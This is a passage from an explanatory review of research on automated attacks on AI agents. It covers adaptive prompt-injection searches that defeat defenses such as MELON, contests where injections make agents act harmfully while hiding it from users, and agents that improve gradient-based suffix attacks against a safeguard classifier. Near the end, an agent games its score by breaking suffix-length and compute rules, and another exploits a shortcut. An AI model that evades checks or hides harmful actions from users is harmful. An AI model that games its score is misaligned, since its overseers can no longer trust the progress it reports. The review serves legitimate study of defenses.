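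The search needs the critic because AgentDojo's check returns false for both near misses and hopeless attempts. A mistake by the critic does much less harm here than a mistake by the judge did in GPTFuzzer. If the critic overrates an injection, the search wastes some attempts on it, but the injection still has to produce the forbidden action to count as a success. When the defense was a detector, the search also received the detector's confidence score as feedback.

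A search can adapt to a particular defense, such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from an injection. Without any information about MELON, the search found some injections that happened to work only in the first run. Given a description of MELON, it found injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

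Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. This mattered most for the jailbreak defenses RPO and Circuit Breakers, which have no exact test of success.

The results are strong evidence against these 12 defenses, but the process was only partly automatic. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense and wrote a scoring rule for it. They also set no limit on computation, so the percentages don't show how much is needed to break a defense.

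None of the 12 defenses works by restricting what the agent can do. AgentDojo had tested a simple defense of that kind, in which the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. An agent that has picked only the tool for reading email can't be tricked into sending any. This defense reduced the attack's success rate to 7.5%, although in 17% of cases the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. The attack was a fixed text, and an adaptive one might succeed more often, but it could not give the agent a tool it doesn't have.

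### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo. The participants defeated all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of defenses and scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants' combined success rate was 100%.

The comparison is uneven because a challenge counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it. The participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which gave them detailed feedback on each attempt. The result shows that the search missed attacks that people could find, but not that a typical participant was better than the search.

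Automated attackers also do better over several rounds. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the earlier responses, while the defender started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Some of this gain would have occurred without feedback, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

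### Actions the user would not notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack usually had to make an agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final answer. Concealment matters because a user who sees that an agent has sent a strange email may still be able to limit the damage. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

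A program checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with a pattern. Deciding whether the answer gave the attack away took interpretation, so a judge model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and every score had to be above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both tests, seven used only the program and two used only the judge. The judge's input left out the attacker's text, which removed the most direct way for an injection to hijack the judge.

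The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures are useful mainly for understanding the measurement.

The second test greatly lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the judge. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts with the harmful action passed, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. Checking only the action would have roughly doubled the published rate for Gemini and quadrupled it for Opus 4.5.

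The success rate depends even more on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack worked on it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. The companies' extra filters were also off, at the researchers' request. These conditions favored the attackers, but the attempts include those of beginners and the early failures of experts, so a skilled attacker could have a much higher success rate than the average.

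Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts increased. This does not necessarily contradict Böhme and Falk's finding that each new bug in a program takes far more work than the last, because they counted distinct bugs and the competition removed only exact duplicates. In the set of successful attacks that the researchers later collected, 63 nearly identical texts worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Many of the 8,648 successes may therefore exploit the same few weaknesses, as thousands of AFL's crashing inputs did.

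A successful injection is also less reproducible than a crash. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed on the same model they had worked on before. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The program still checked each run correctly, but a single success doesn't show how often an attack will work.

In the reruns, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also transferred to the other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time on each. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks in the set had worked on Opus 4.5, so its figures are less certain than the others.

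Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and commented on its design. The company Gray Swan AI ran it and hid the models' names from participants, which reduces the concern that Anthropic's involvement influenced the ranking.

### Agents that rewrite the attack

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that improve the attack program instead of writing injections. An agent had to produce an algorithm that would work on many targets, whereas in AutoAdvExBench it had to break one given defense. The paper covers attackers who have a model's parameters and can compute gradients.

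These attacks add a short run of tokens, called a suffix, to the model's input. They search for a suffix x that makes the model produce a chosen target text with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. The loss is

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each target token after reading the input and the target tokens before it. If a target has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If a better suffix raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21. The search therefore gets a precise number for every failed attempt. (The losses that *Claudini* reports appear to be averages over the target's tokens.)

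Most of the earlier methods derive from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to guess which token replacements in the suffix would lower the loss, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. The guesses need testing because the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and tokens can't change by small amounts. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a 20-token suffix.

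The agents began with the code and results of 33 earlier methods. In each round, an agent read the existing results, wrote a new method as a Python class, ran it on a fixed computing budget and used the resulting loss to decide what to try next. At least for the loss, this meets Heelan's condition that an agent must be able to check its work quickly without a person.

### Results on two defended models

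The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that decides whether a message is safe under a given safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested the methods on 40 others.

| Method | Success rate | Loss on the 40 test requests | Loss on the development request |
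|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, second run | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agent, first run | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The best earlier method, I-GCG, succeeded on 19 of the 40 requests, and the agent's best method succeeded on 32 (80%). Chance alone can't plausibly explain that gap. The 80% is probably somewhat too high, though, because the researchers picked the best version from each run by its success on these same 40 requests. They picked the best earlier method the same way, but from fewer versions.

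In the second experiment, the agents had to make three small models output sequences of ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the researchers expected success to depend on better searching. They then applied the resulting methods unchanged to Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger version of a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. They put the suffix in text that the model should not obey, and it had to make the model output one fixed word instead of answering the user.

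The best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases. After the researchers tuned the earlier methods with Optuna, a program that adjusts an algorithm's settings automatically, the best of them reached 82%. The algorithms were developed without Meta-SecAlign-70B but still used its gradients to build each suffix, so the 100% doesn't mean that ready-made suffixes worked on an unfamiliar model. Making a model output a fixed word is also easier than making an agent transfer money, although Nasr and colleagues' text-based search had already broken Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo's tasks.

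### Recombination and the library

The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. The best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 were the same combination of two earlier ideas, with different settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a search that had stopped improving, such as randomly changing a few tokens of the best suffix.

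The agents depended heavily on the library. With all 33 methods, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on the random targets. With only GCG and internet access, it reached 2.12, even though it found another published method online. With the same restriction, GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings, and its loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03.

The researchers suspect that the setup was partly responsible for the lack of new ideas. An agent could learn only from complete attack runs, while a person would also try out half-finished ideas and look at why they failed. This may be true, but the experiments didn't test it. Yao and colleagues' A³ could not find an attack that required a technique missing from its list, and these agents may have a milder form of the same weakness.

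*Claudini* argues that developers should, at a minimum, test any new defense against attacks improved this way. This is a reasonable demand where gradients are available, since the agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, plus five graphics processors per run. If a defense differed greatly from those the library's methods were built to attack, surviving the test would be weaker evidence that it works.

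### When the loss and the goal part

The loss is only a proxy for whether a suffix produces the output the attacker wants, so a suffix with a lower loss can still fail. Suppose a model always outputs its most likely next token and the target has ten tokens. If one suffix gives each target token a probability of 0.6, the model produces the whole target, and the average loss is 0.51. If a second suffix gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 but the tenth only 0.4, while a different token has 0.6, the average loss is only 0.10, but the model gets the tenth token wrong.

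A low loss may also be specific to the example used in development. In the table for the safeguard model, TAO has the lowest loss on the development request but also the lowest success rate. The five methods rank in the same order by loss on the test requests as by success rate.

Agents can widen the gap on purpose. In the first run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points to find a lucky one, and got around the computing limit by starting each run from the best suffix of the previous one. These tricks reduced the loss from about 1.19, the best legitimate result, to 0.028. They did not help on the test requests, so the researchers could tell that the algorithm had not improved.

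Testing on new examples of the same task doesn't expose every shortcut. On the random targets, GPT-5.5 found one within eight attempts. The suffix had room for 15 tokens and the target had only ten, so the attack could copy the target into the suffix and have the model repeat it. This attack had a loss of 0.09 in development and 0.04 on new random targets, lower in both cases than any other method in the comparison. The researchers excluded it because it was not a better search algorithm. Its weakness appeared only on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where it did worse than the best of the earlier methods tuned with Optuna.

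A suffix that produces the target may still not be usable. The researchers gave the model the suffix directly as token numbers, but an attacker would usually have to send text, and some of the suffixes may split into different tokens when the model's software reads them as text. AEG dealt with a similar problem by running each exploit on the real program. Each suffix could likewise be sent as text and tested again. An attacker who got past the safeguard model would still have to make the chatbot behind it answer the request.
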